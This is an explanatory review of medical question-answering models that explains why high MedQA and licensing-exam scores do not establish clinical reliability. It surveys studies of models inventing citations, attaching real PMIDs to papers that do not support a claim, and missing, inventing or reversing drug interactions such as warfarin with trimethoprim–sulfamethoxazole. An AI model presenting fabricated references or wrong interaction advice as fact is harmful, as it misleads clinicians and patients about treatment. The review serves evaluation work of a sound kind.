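# Hallucinated Citations and Drug-Interaction Errors in Medical AI: Why Passing a Licensing Exam Does Not Establish Clinical Reliability

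## Medical question-answering models and the exams they pass

Medical question-answering models are large language models that doctors and the public consult about symptoms, diagnoses and treatments. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, are products for clinicians that search the medical literature before answering. The best models now correctly answer nearly all multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Developers and researchers often cite such scores as evidence that a model is ready for clinical use.

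The same models make errors that a multiple-choice exam cannot detect. When answering an open question, a model may support its advice by citing a study that does not exist, or a real study about something else. It may also miss a drug interaction, which is a change in a drug's effect or blood level caused by another drug taken with it, or warn of an interaction that has no pharmacological basis. Invented studies and invented interactions are both hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or have no basis in its sources. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes any misleading medical content a model generates.

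### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The software picks one, usually among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds, each depending on all the tokens before it. The probabilities are set by training. Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a huge body of text, then adjust them again to favour answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Many current models use the same process to generate a long stretch of working before the final answer.

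A multiple-choice question needs very little of this machinery. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, gave four models the Spanish exam for specialist training and asked for nothing but the number of the correct option. They read off the probability q that each model assigned to each option number as the first token of its reply, then rescaled the four values so that they added up to one:

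p₁ = q₁ / (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄), and likewise for the other options.

The model only ranked the four option labels and did not write any medical text. Each option's p was its share of the total probability the model gave to the four labels. The option with the largest p counted as the model's answer, and that p counted as its confidence. For example, if a model gives option 4 a probability of 0.70, gives the other three options 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over irrelevant tokens, its answer is option 4, with a confidence of 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%.

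A closed-book answer is one that a model produces from training alone. With search, the software first finds documents and gives their text to the model, which writes its answer from them. An agent's output includes commands to other programs, such as a database or a dose calculator. The software runs each command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another command. *MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) includes tasks of this type in its set of clinical tests. In one, the model must turn a clinical question into a query on a database of patient records, and the graders run the query to see whether it returns the right rows. In another, MedCalc, the model must extract the relevant values from a patient's notes and compute a score or a dose to within 5%.

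A model's score can depend heavily on the information it is given. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit of MedCalc in which Krohn-Grimberghe corrected more than twenty errors in the benchmark's calculators. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking then scored 95–97% when it was given the calculator's specification. Much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty had come from having to recall formulas without a reference.

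Researchers disagree about whether clinical products that search the literature outperform general models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and three general models on 1,000 items, some of them exam questions and some open health conversations. The general models did better. OpenEvidence's cofounder Daniel Nadler objected that the general models' training data may have included the test questions, a problem known as data contamination (quoted in Spichak, 2026). UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that the four clinical products they tested outperformed the leading general models on cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists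 for advice. The two teams measured different things, and the ranking may well depend on the task.

### The US licensing exam and MedQA

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps. Step 1 covers the sciences underlying medicine, Step 2 covers clinical knowledge, and Step 3, which most candidates take during their first years of supervised practice, covers managing patients. A typical question begins with a vignette, a paragraph giving a patient's age, complaint, history and test results, and the candidate then chooses the best answer from a list. Step 3 also includes simulated cases on a computer.

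A candidate needs roughly 60% of the questions right to pass, a standard fixed in advance regardless of how other candidates do. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so an unsure candidate should always guess. The Spanish examiners, however, give three points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for a blank. If a candidate has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points, which is positive only when p is above one quarter. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that none of their four models could gain by leaving questions blank under this rule, because even their least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time.

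State medical boards require human candidates to have a medical degree and at least a year of supervised postgraduate training as well as a pass on the USMLE. During that training, senior doctors watch them take histories, prescribe and deal with the consequences. Until 2020 the USMLE also included a test in which candidates examined actors playing patients, but its sponsors have since dropped it and left the assessment of these skills to medical schools and training programmes. The written exam therefore certifies candidates' knowledge, while others assess their conduct with patients. A model that takes the same exam has not had its conduct with patients assessed in this way, which is one reason researchers dispute what its score is worth.

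Most published "USMLE scores" for models come from MedQA, the best-known benchmark of multiple-choice questions taken from or modelled on doctors' licensing exams. Jin and colleagues released it in 2020. Its US portion has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Most researchers use a version with four options, on which random guessing scores 25%. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key. MedQA has no pass mark, so the 60% line in press reports comes from the real exam.

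### Scores from 2020 to 2026

When MedQA appeared, the best system its creators tried got 36.7% of the US questions right. In 2022 Codex, an OpenAI model built mainly for writing code, reached 60.2% with a few worked examples in its prompt. Google's Med-PaLM, a model adapted to medicine, scored 67.2% at the end of that year. In early 2023, Kung and colleagues drew public attention by reporting that ChatGPT, a general chatbot with no specific medical training, performed at or near the pass mark on USMLE questions. Later in 2023 GPT-4 reached 86.1% on MedQA, and Med-PaLM 2 did about as well. All of these systems are now several generations old.

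In *From Small to Large* (2026), published in November, the best of fourteen models scored 94.7%, which leaves about 67 of the test's 1,273 questions wrong. Ten of the fourteen beat GPT-4's 2023 figure, as did Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model got every MedQA question right in September. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5*, published in July, had already described MedQA as near its ceiling and no longer able to separate leading models.

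Scores on other medical benchmarks have risen much less than scores on the licensing exam. On MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance-exam questions, the best model in *From Small to Large* scored 10.1 points above the best 2023 result but still below human experts. On PubMedQA, where the model answers a question about the abstract of a biomedical paper, the best score rose only from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6% in 2026. Of the two 2026 papers, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* describes PubMedQA as near its ceiling too, whereas *From Small to Large* describes only the licensing-exam benchmark as saturated.

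Hospitals can get a strong exam result without a leading model. All four models in the Spanish study ran on a single graphics card of the sort a hospital could own. One, Google's Gemma-3-27B, would have ranked about 1,628th in the country on the 2023 exam, with 43 of 45 specialties still open at that rank.

### One interaction, asked two ways

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes and clots. The margin between too little and too much is narrow, so patients have regular blood tests of their INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The target for most patients is between 2 and 3. Many other drugs raise or lower the INR, so examiners often ask about warfarin. A USMLE-style question might read as follows.

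> A 68-year-old woman takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation. Her INR has been stable at 2.2 to 2.7 for a year. Six days after starting an antibiotic, she has bleeding gums and bruises on both arms. Her INR is 6.1. Which antibiotic is the most likely cause?
>
> (A) Fosfomycin
> (B) Nitrofurantoin
> (C) Rifampin
> (D) Trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole

The answer is D. Sulfamethoxazole blocks CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that clears the more potent form of warfarin, so warfarin builds up. Rifampin speeds up warfarin's removal and lowers the INR. The other two usually have little effect on the INR.

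Outside the exam hall the same matter might reach a chatbot from the woman's daughter, five days earlier:

> My mum is 68 and on warfarin for her heartbeat. The walk-in clinic gave her Bactrim yesterday for a bladder infection and she's had two tablets. She takes something for her knees as well. Should she stop it? Please show me the studies.

A doctor might type a shorter question, such as "68-year-old on warfarin, last INR 2.4, reduced kidney function, started trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole yesterday for cystitis. Continue with a lower warfarin dose or switch antibiotic? Cite evidence with PMIDs." A PMID is the number that identifies a record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

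The pharmacology has not changed, but a good answer now has to do several things that the exam item did not require.

- It has to raise the interaction unprompted. The exam item supplies the bleeding and the INR of 6.1 and asks which drug is to blame. The daughter has noticed nothing wrong and mentions no interaction.
- It has to connect the brand name Bactrim with trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole.
- It has to ask for what is missing. If the knee medicine is ibuprofen or a similar painkiller, it adds a bleeding risk of its own. Kidney function matters too, because nitrofurantoin, an obvious substitute, suits patients with poor kidneys badly.
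- It has to say what to do, and how soon. The daughter's "it" could mean the antibiotic or the warfarin. Stopping warfarin without advice carries a risk of stroke, and leaving the infection untreated is dangerous as well. She needs to know whom to call today, when her mother should have her INR tested, and which signs of bleeding mean going to hospital.
- It has to supply references from scratch, each with authors, title, journal, year and perhaps a PMID. Every one must exist, and must support the sentence it is attached to.
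- It has to admit where the evidence runs out. The exam item always has a best answer among its options, while the doctor's question about the size of a dose reduction may not have one that trials can settle.

Grading also changes. A computer can mark option D instantly, but grading the reply to the daughter requires deciding what a good answer contains and then checking the reply for it. The grader is often a model judge, a second language model that works from a list of criteria.

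### Who asks these questions

Many doctors put questions to these models. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February, found that 72% of responding US physicians used AI for at least one purpose in practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis.

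A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who had used OpenEvidence, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians submitted about 270 million queries. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of those queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) adds that 33.1% concerned treatment, and that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the asker's own field, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured how widely clinicians use the product but did not check whether its answers were right.

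Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of these users called the information at least somewhat helpful, but this measures satisfaction rather than accuracy, since few patients can check a claim about liver enzymes. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of those monthly users, 69% felt confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true.

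In an American Medical Association survey, 68% of physicians said they would sometimes or definitely want patients to use AI for questions about medications and side effects, the highest share for any task listed. Some patients have few alternatives. In an earlier KFF poll, from March 2026, 19% of people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular provider.

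## Hallucinated citations: four kinds and how common each is

A doctor who asks a chatbot for PMIDs on warfarin will usually get some. Each reference can fail in one of four ways, some much easier to notice than others. Researchers use different names for these failures and different denominators to count them, which is partly why published hallucination rates for citations range from zero to above 90%.

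### What can be wrong with a reference

A fabricated citation refers to a publication that does not exist. It usually names a real journal and plausible authors. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a comparison of surgical information from nine AI models, describes made-up articles with believable titles and made-up web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. Fabricated citations have also appeared in published medical papers.

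Other references name a real publication but get its authors, year, journal or identifier wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a response that gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study of fat tissue with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. Sometimes nearly the whole record belongs to a different paper. In a case from *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), the correct reference was a 2016 paper on a urinary-tract cancer, with Yamashita as first author. GPT-5 returned the journal, volume and pages of another 2016 paper on the same disease, also with Yamashita as first author.

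A reference can also be accurate in every detail but lead to a paper about something else. In an example from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a model was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. It wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91% and cited PMID 34407296, which is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text.

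The hardest error to spot is a citation to a paper that is on the right topic but does not support the claim, because readers can catch it only by comparing the claim with the paper. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) found one in the output of their own system, which writes its answers from a database of published findings. The output gave the prevalence of antibodies to a muscle protein called MuSK as 6%, but the cited paper reported 4.2%.

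The term "wrong-paper citation" covers both off-topic papers and on-topic papers that fail to support the claim, and most researchers who count such citations do not separate the two. Whether an error counts as a wrong paper or a wrong detail also depends on which part of the reference the reader checks. A reader can find the fat-tissue study by searching for its title, but the PMID in the citation leads to an orthodontics paper. A team that checks only PMIDs will therefore report this error as a wrong paper, while a team that checks titles will report it as a wrong identifier.

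Some references are too vague to classify. Ahmed and colleagues noted that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when not asked for PMIDs, gave references such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", which brings up more than 600 results in PubMed.

### Why a guessed PMID usually resolves

PubMed gives each record a number, called a PMID, in the order it adds them, and by 2025 the numbers had passed 40 million. Nearly every number up to the latest belongs to a record, so one picked at random from that range will almost always lead to a real one. A PMID doesn't encode the subject, journal or author, and it has no check digit to expose a typing error. For a disease with 20,000 papers among 40 million records, the chance that a random PMID leads to one of those papers is about one in 2,000.

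Ahmed and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases and had three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3) answer from memory and cite a PMID for every clinical claim. The models produced 1,155 PMIDs. Only 80 (6.9%) did not exist, while 921 (about 80%) belonged to papers in unrelated fields and 154 (13.3%) to papers on neuromuscular disease.

A rate of 13.3% is far above chance, so the models must have learned something about which PMIDs go with which papers. But the standard was lenient, because the team counted any paper on neuromuscular disease as relevant, whether or not it supported the claim. Most of the problem came from telling the models to cite sources. When the team left out that instruction, four models gave a total of two PMIDs across all the scenarios, both for papers in unrelated fields.

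Other invented identifiers are less likely than PMIDs to lead to a real record. The US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, has assigned only a small part of its number range, so an invented trial number usually leads nowhere. A DOI, the identifier that publishers attach to articles, is a longer string that starts with a publisher's code, and a wholly invented one usually fails too. But Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, often found DOIs that were wrong only in the last digit and so pointed to a completely different paper. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a DOI is correct, and almost no evidence that a PMID is.

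### References from memory

The first counts, from 2023 and 2024, cover models that are now several generations old. Walters and Wilder (2023), as summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), asked for references on 42 topics from many disciplines and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% and GPT-4 18%. Chelli and colleagues (2024) tested models against published medical reviews and found hallucination rates of 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. Aljamaan (2024) proposed the Reference Hallucination Score, which adds up errors in six bibliographic items and in the reference's relevance to the prompt, so a higher score is worse. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, the search engine Perplexity 7, and the literature-search tools Elicit and SciSpace 1. Irrelevance was the most common error, affecting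 308 of 500 references, while 169 had a faulty title. Because the score is a sum, a reference to a useful paper that gets several details wrong can score worse than a flawless reference to an irrelevant one.

Topaz and colleagues have since run a much larger test. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it, with web search off. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and gave 24,518 usable responses. The team graded these without using a language model. Its software looked up every title in four indexes, and people reviewed the near matches.

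The models invented the publication in 55.4% of responses. In another 12.0% the title was real but no identifier led to it, and in 30.9% the title was real and at least one identifier worked. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%. The five models released in 2026 did better but still invented 35.3% of their references and got every checked field right in only 31.8% of responses.

Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those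 references and Sonnet in 28.7%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, at 10.2% of all prompts, but it declined 52.1% of the prompts, saying it could not supply reliable details. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. Which rate matters depends on whether the user would rather have no reference than a doubtful one.

These rates probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. The prompts required a complete reference, the set included several small models that few doctors would use, and in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself a published fabrication. But Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so their figures leave out wrong-paper citations.

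Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test, closer to how patients ask, in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*. They put 20 patient questions about rosacea, a skin disease, to the free versions of the three chatbots with search off, then asked each chatbot for the external references it had used. The chatbots had used none, so any list they gave was a reconstruction. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave references for every question, 152 and 103 in total. Among the answers that contained invented references, the invented share of the list ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek.

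Tiller and colleagues ran the most widely reported audit of consumer chatbots in February 2025 and published it in *BMJ Open* in 2026. They put 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots, 250 in all, and asked for scientific references. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022.

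CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* (2026) gives a median completeness score of 40% for the chatbots' references, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. A missing page number also lowers that score, so it does not measure how often references were invented. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) does not give the number of references or state whether search was on. The researchers remark that chatbots do not consult live data by default, which suggests that search was off.

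The same audit rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic. Forty of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions rather than ones with a set answer. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the figures. The audit is weak evidence about the models of late 2026 because all five chatbot versions it tested are long out of date.

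### What search and settings change

Pastucha and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4.0 and 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro for papers on guidelines in 25 areas of ear, nose and throat medicine, on three consecutive days. They also ran ChatGPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search on. The six set-ups returned 1,947 references. The two with search were the most accurate, but ChatGPT still averaged only 51% and Gemini 41%.

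Between 0% and 26% of the references were completely fabricated, depending on the set-up and the day. Many of the other errors were wrong DOIs and wrong authors. The wrongly added authors were often people whose work appeared on the same web page, so a model can access the right page and still copy the wrong part. Answers also changed from day to day, and the chatbots included a topic's central guideline in all three sessions for at most 20% of topics.

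One conference abstract suggests that turning on a model's reasoning matters more than turning on search. *Configuration over Content* (Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz, 2026) was presented in November at a meeting of ISPOR, a society for health economics. The researchers asked one unnamed commercial model to write reviews of how common type 2 diabetes is, at three levels of detail. They tested the paid version with reasoning and search each on and off, and also tested the free version. Across 152 references, the model invented 1 of 71 with reasoning on, 21 of 54 with it off, and 5 of 27 in the free version. When reasoning was off, search did not make invented references less common.

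The gap between 1 in 71 and 21 in 54 would be too large to be chance if the references were independent, but they all come from a handful of reviews on one disease. Even if they were independent, 1 in 71 would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. All three authors also work for Nested Knowledge, a company that sells software for literature reviews, and the abstract ends by recommending purpose-built tools. Still, the finding is useful to anyone comparing studies, because two teams can test the same model and get 1% and 39% if one of them left off a setting that many papers do not report.

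Results from other recent studies vary just as much:

- *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of the chatbot invented 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, or 7.1%. Fewer than half of the references were correct in all seven fields.
- In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, no tool invented anything in lists of up to ten references. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh place and nine of them on one emerging topic.
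- *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented references from every chat tool except OpenEvidence.
- In the surgical comparison, five of the nine models invented nothing, including ChatGPT-5 with extended reasoning and Grok 4. The older Grok 3 invented 34% of its references.

The cardiology result suggests that if a user asks for 22 papers and the search returns fewer good ones, the model may fill the remaining places from memory.

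De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, objected that tests such as Aljamaan's tell the model which fields to supply, which few users do. In March 2026 they asked four free chatbots, in Italian, simply to cite ten articles on a subject, and repeated each request three times. Of the 360 references requested, 128 were articles that existed exactly as described. Many of the rest were never supplied, or were books, reports or websites instead of articles. Grok gave 71 correct references out of 90 and ChatGPT gave 46 out of 90, while Perplexity, which is built around search, often invented references.

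### OpenBioRQ: real papers, wrong claims

None of these counts measures how often a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. Jeong set out to measure that in June 2026 with OpenBioRQ, a set of 12,553 unsettled biomedical research questions. Jeong chose unsettled questions because a model may do well on a test with an answer key by reproducing the expected source. Without a key, it has to find evidence and match it to its own claims. Jeong ran three models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1, as agents. Each could use ten biomedical tools, including PubMed and the US trial registry, for up to ten rounds before answering.

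Jeong first checked whether each citation's identifier led to a record. About 35 of 4,863 (0.7%) did not. An earlier check had given a rate more than ten times as high because the program counted requests that the databases temporarily refused as missing records. More than 99% of the identifiers from DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 worked, compared with 84.7% of those from GLM-5.1. Most of the identifiers GLM-5.1 made up were trial numbers.

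A model judge, again GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract of each cited record and decided whether it supported the claim. Of 4,649 real citations, it rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Only the last group counts as wrong-paper citations. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different company, judged the citations independently and put the wrong-paper rate at 10.6%.

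| Model that wrote the answer | Real citations | Wrong-paper, GLM-5.1 as judge | Wrong-paper, Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations. GLM-5.1's rate is based on only 97 citations, though both judges, including GLM-5.1 itself, ranked that model worst.

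Both judges were language models, and no medical expert has yet checked their verdicts. One author without clinical training read 50 citations from a sample weighted towards suspected errors and marked 6 as wrong-paper. GLM-5.1 had marked 18 of the same 50, and Claude 11. All three agreed on the obvious cases, such as an environmental-chemistry paper cited for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer. They disagreed about papers on the right topic. Either the models were too strict, or the human reader assumed that a paper on the right topic supported the claim.

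Off-topic citations therefore clearly occur, but the number of on-topic papers that fail to support the claims they are cited for could be higher or lower than estimated. When Jeong had 25 of the "partly supporting" citations judged again by a stricter standard, 10 failed, which would raise the wrong-paper rate to about 25%. Reading full papers instead of abstracts made little difference, giving a rate of 16.1% among 149 citations.

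Jeong measured how often DeepSeek-V4 used its search tools. The model answered 31.3% of 1,969 questions without a single search, and 62% of a harder set. Some of the wrong-paper citations may therefore come from memory. Jeong also found a much higher error rate in the benchmark's reference answers, which a language model had written. Almost all of their PMIDs resolved, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations did not support the claim. The citation audit did not cover the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

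Jeong's 0.7% can't be compared directly with the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for 2026 models, because Topaz and colleagues counted invented titles while Jeong counted dead identifiers, and guessed PMIDs are seldom dead. The PMIDs that Ahmed and colleagues collected from models without search make a fairer comparison. Of those, 6.9% led nowhere and about 80% led to papers in an unrelated field. With tools, 0.7% led nowhere and 15.9% did not support the claim. The drop is large on both measures, though its size is approximate because the models and questions differ.

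Systems that look papers up thus now rarely invent them, at least when they use their tools and the user does not ask for more papers than the search returns. When models answer from memory, they still often invent papers. In both cases, they still give wrong authors and identifiers and cite real papers that do not support the claim.

### Is a real but wrong reference more dangerous?

Jeong hypothesizes that a real PMID attached to an unsupported clinical claim may do more damage than an obvious fabrication, because the working link makes the claim seem more credible. Jeong did not measure readers' trust or harm to patients. Ahmed and colleagues go further and call such citations worse than none, because a doctor who checks quickly will find a real paper and may stop there. They did not test this on doctors.

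Software can look up an identifier in a fraction of a second, so a developer can easily remove references that lead nowhere. Nearly all the citation errors that still reach users will then involve real papers, and users who have learned that the links work have less reason to read the papers.

But the argument fits some wrong-paper citations much better than others. Anyone who opens PMID 34407296 to check a claim about vaccines sees an eye study and knows at once that the citation is wrong. An invented reference can take longer to expose, because failing to find a paper does not prove that it does not exist. A reader who never opens the reference will find an invented paper and an irrelevant one equally convincing. The greater danger is probably a paper on the right drug and the right disease that reports a different result, because its title looks right and only the results section would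 show the error. The lenient verdicts of Jeong's human reader are consistent with this, although they come from one person and 50 citations.

The harm also depends on whether the claim itself is false. In the vaccine example it was about right, so a patient who relied on it would not have been harmed. Across 879 answers, Jeong found no detectable link between having a wrong-paper citation and failing a separate check that the answer rested on real evidence (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). A bad reference is thus a poor guide to whether the rest of the answer is sound. False advice is dangerous when its reference is convincing enough to stop the reader checking further, and none of these studies measured how often that happens. Researchers could test how references affect doctors' decisions by giving them the same false recommendation with an invented reference, an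 off-topic one, an on-topic one or none, and counting how many would follow it.

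## Drug-interaction errors: missed, invented and misjudged

A model can attach a bad reference to sound advice, as in the vaccine example, but a drug-interaction error makes the advice itself wrong. A patient who follows it may take two drugs that are dangerous together or stop one they need.

Published results on drug interactions vary as much as those on citations. Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in October 2025 and marked 95% of its answers correct. A month earlier, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5 the drug lists of intensive-care patients. Only 80 of its 726 warnings, or 11%, concerned an interaction that the hospital's reference database rates as serious. The two results are compatible because Lee and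 colleagues counted how often the model caught known interactions, while the 11% is the share of its warnings that concerned serious ones.

### How one drug affects another

In one of the two main kinds of drug interaction, one drug changes the amount of another in the blood, often by blocking or speeding up the enzymes that break it down. For example, enzymes of the CYP3A family break down tacrolimus, which stops the body rejecting a transplanted kidney. The antifungal fluconazole and the heart drug diltiazem block those enzymes, so tacrolimus builds up and can poison the kidney or the nerves. Doctors often respond by lowering the tacrolimus dose and testing the blood more frequently. A drug that speeds up the enzymes lowers the tacrolimus level, and the patient may reject the kidney.

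Two drugs can also affect the same body function without changing each other's level in the blood. Morphine and the antidepressant duloxetine can both lower blood pressure, and together they may lower it too far. Drugs can also have opposing effects, as when ibuprofen raises the blood pressure of someone who takes tablets to lower it. Measuring drug levels would not reveal either problem, so the doctor has to monitor the patient's blood pressure.

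Many hospitals use commercial databases to look up drug interactions. Two of these, Lexicomp and UpToDate, use the same letter grades. B means no action is needed, C means the doctor should monitor the patient, D means the doctor should consider changing the treatment, and X means the patient should not take the drugs together.

### Four ways to get an interaction wrong

A model may miss a real interaction. In a 2023 test, pharmacists asked ChatGPT whether the COVID-19 antiviral Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, and it replied that nobody had reported an interaction. But the combination can lower blood pressure too much, according to the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023). Such misses are usually errors of omission, in which a model fails to recommend or ask something needed for the patient's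 safety.

A model may also warn of an interaction that has no pharmacological basis, for example because it has misidentified a drug. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the records of British patients. It misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, three times. It implied in one case that the tablets contained the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, in another that they were a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that they were an opioid.

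Sometimes the interaction is real but the model misjudges its severity. A doctor may then withdraw a useful drug because the model rated a minor interaction as major, or fail to act on a major one because the model rated it as minor.

Finally, a model can name the right pair of drugs but get the mechanism or the management wrong, and a test that only checks the pair would mark the answer as correct. Kudaş (2026), in *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?*, found answers that reversed the direction of an interaction, such as claiming that a drug that blocks the breakdown of tacrolimus lowers its level. A doctor who believed this might raise the dose when it should be lowered. In the NHS test, gpt-oss-120b correctly noticed that a patient was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. It then made an error of commission, meaning a harmful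 or inappropriate recommendation, by advising that the methotrexate be withheld without recognising that this could bring back a serious disease or that a specialist should decide.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Researchers describe detection with three measures:

sensitivity = real interactions flagged / all real interactions

specificity = harmless pairs left unflagged / all harmless pairs

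positive predictive value = real interactions flagged / all pairs flagged

If a patient takes ten drugs, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to check. Suppose three of them interact and 42 do not. A model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity will on average flag 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 of the interacting pairs and 42 × 0.10 = 4.2 of the harmless ones. The doctor sees about three true alarms and four false ones, so the positive predictive value is 2.85 / 7.05, or about 40%.

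The false alarms outnumber the true ones because most drug pairs are harmless. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the positive predictive value only to 42%, whereas raising the specificity to 99% would lift it to 87%. The problem grows quickly with the length of the drug list, since five drugs make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. Doctors who receive many useless warnings tend to stop reading them (alert fatigue) and may then miss an important one.

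### Early tests of ChatGPT

The Paxlovid question came from the best-known early test, which is now dated. *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource for medication-related questions* (Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan, 2024) used 39 real questions that Long Island University's drug information service had received in 2022 and 2023. Pharmacists researched the answers before putting the questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which answered ten (26%) satisfactorily. Only eight of its answers gave references, and all eight included fabricated citations. The 26% does not measure performance on interactions specifically, because the most common questions were about treatment, the preparation of medicines and dosage.

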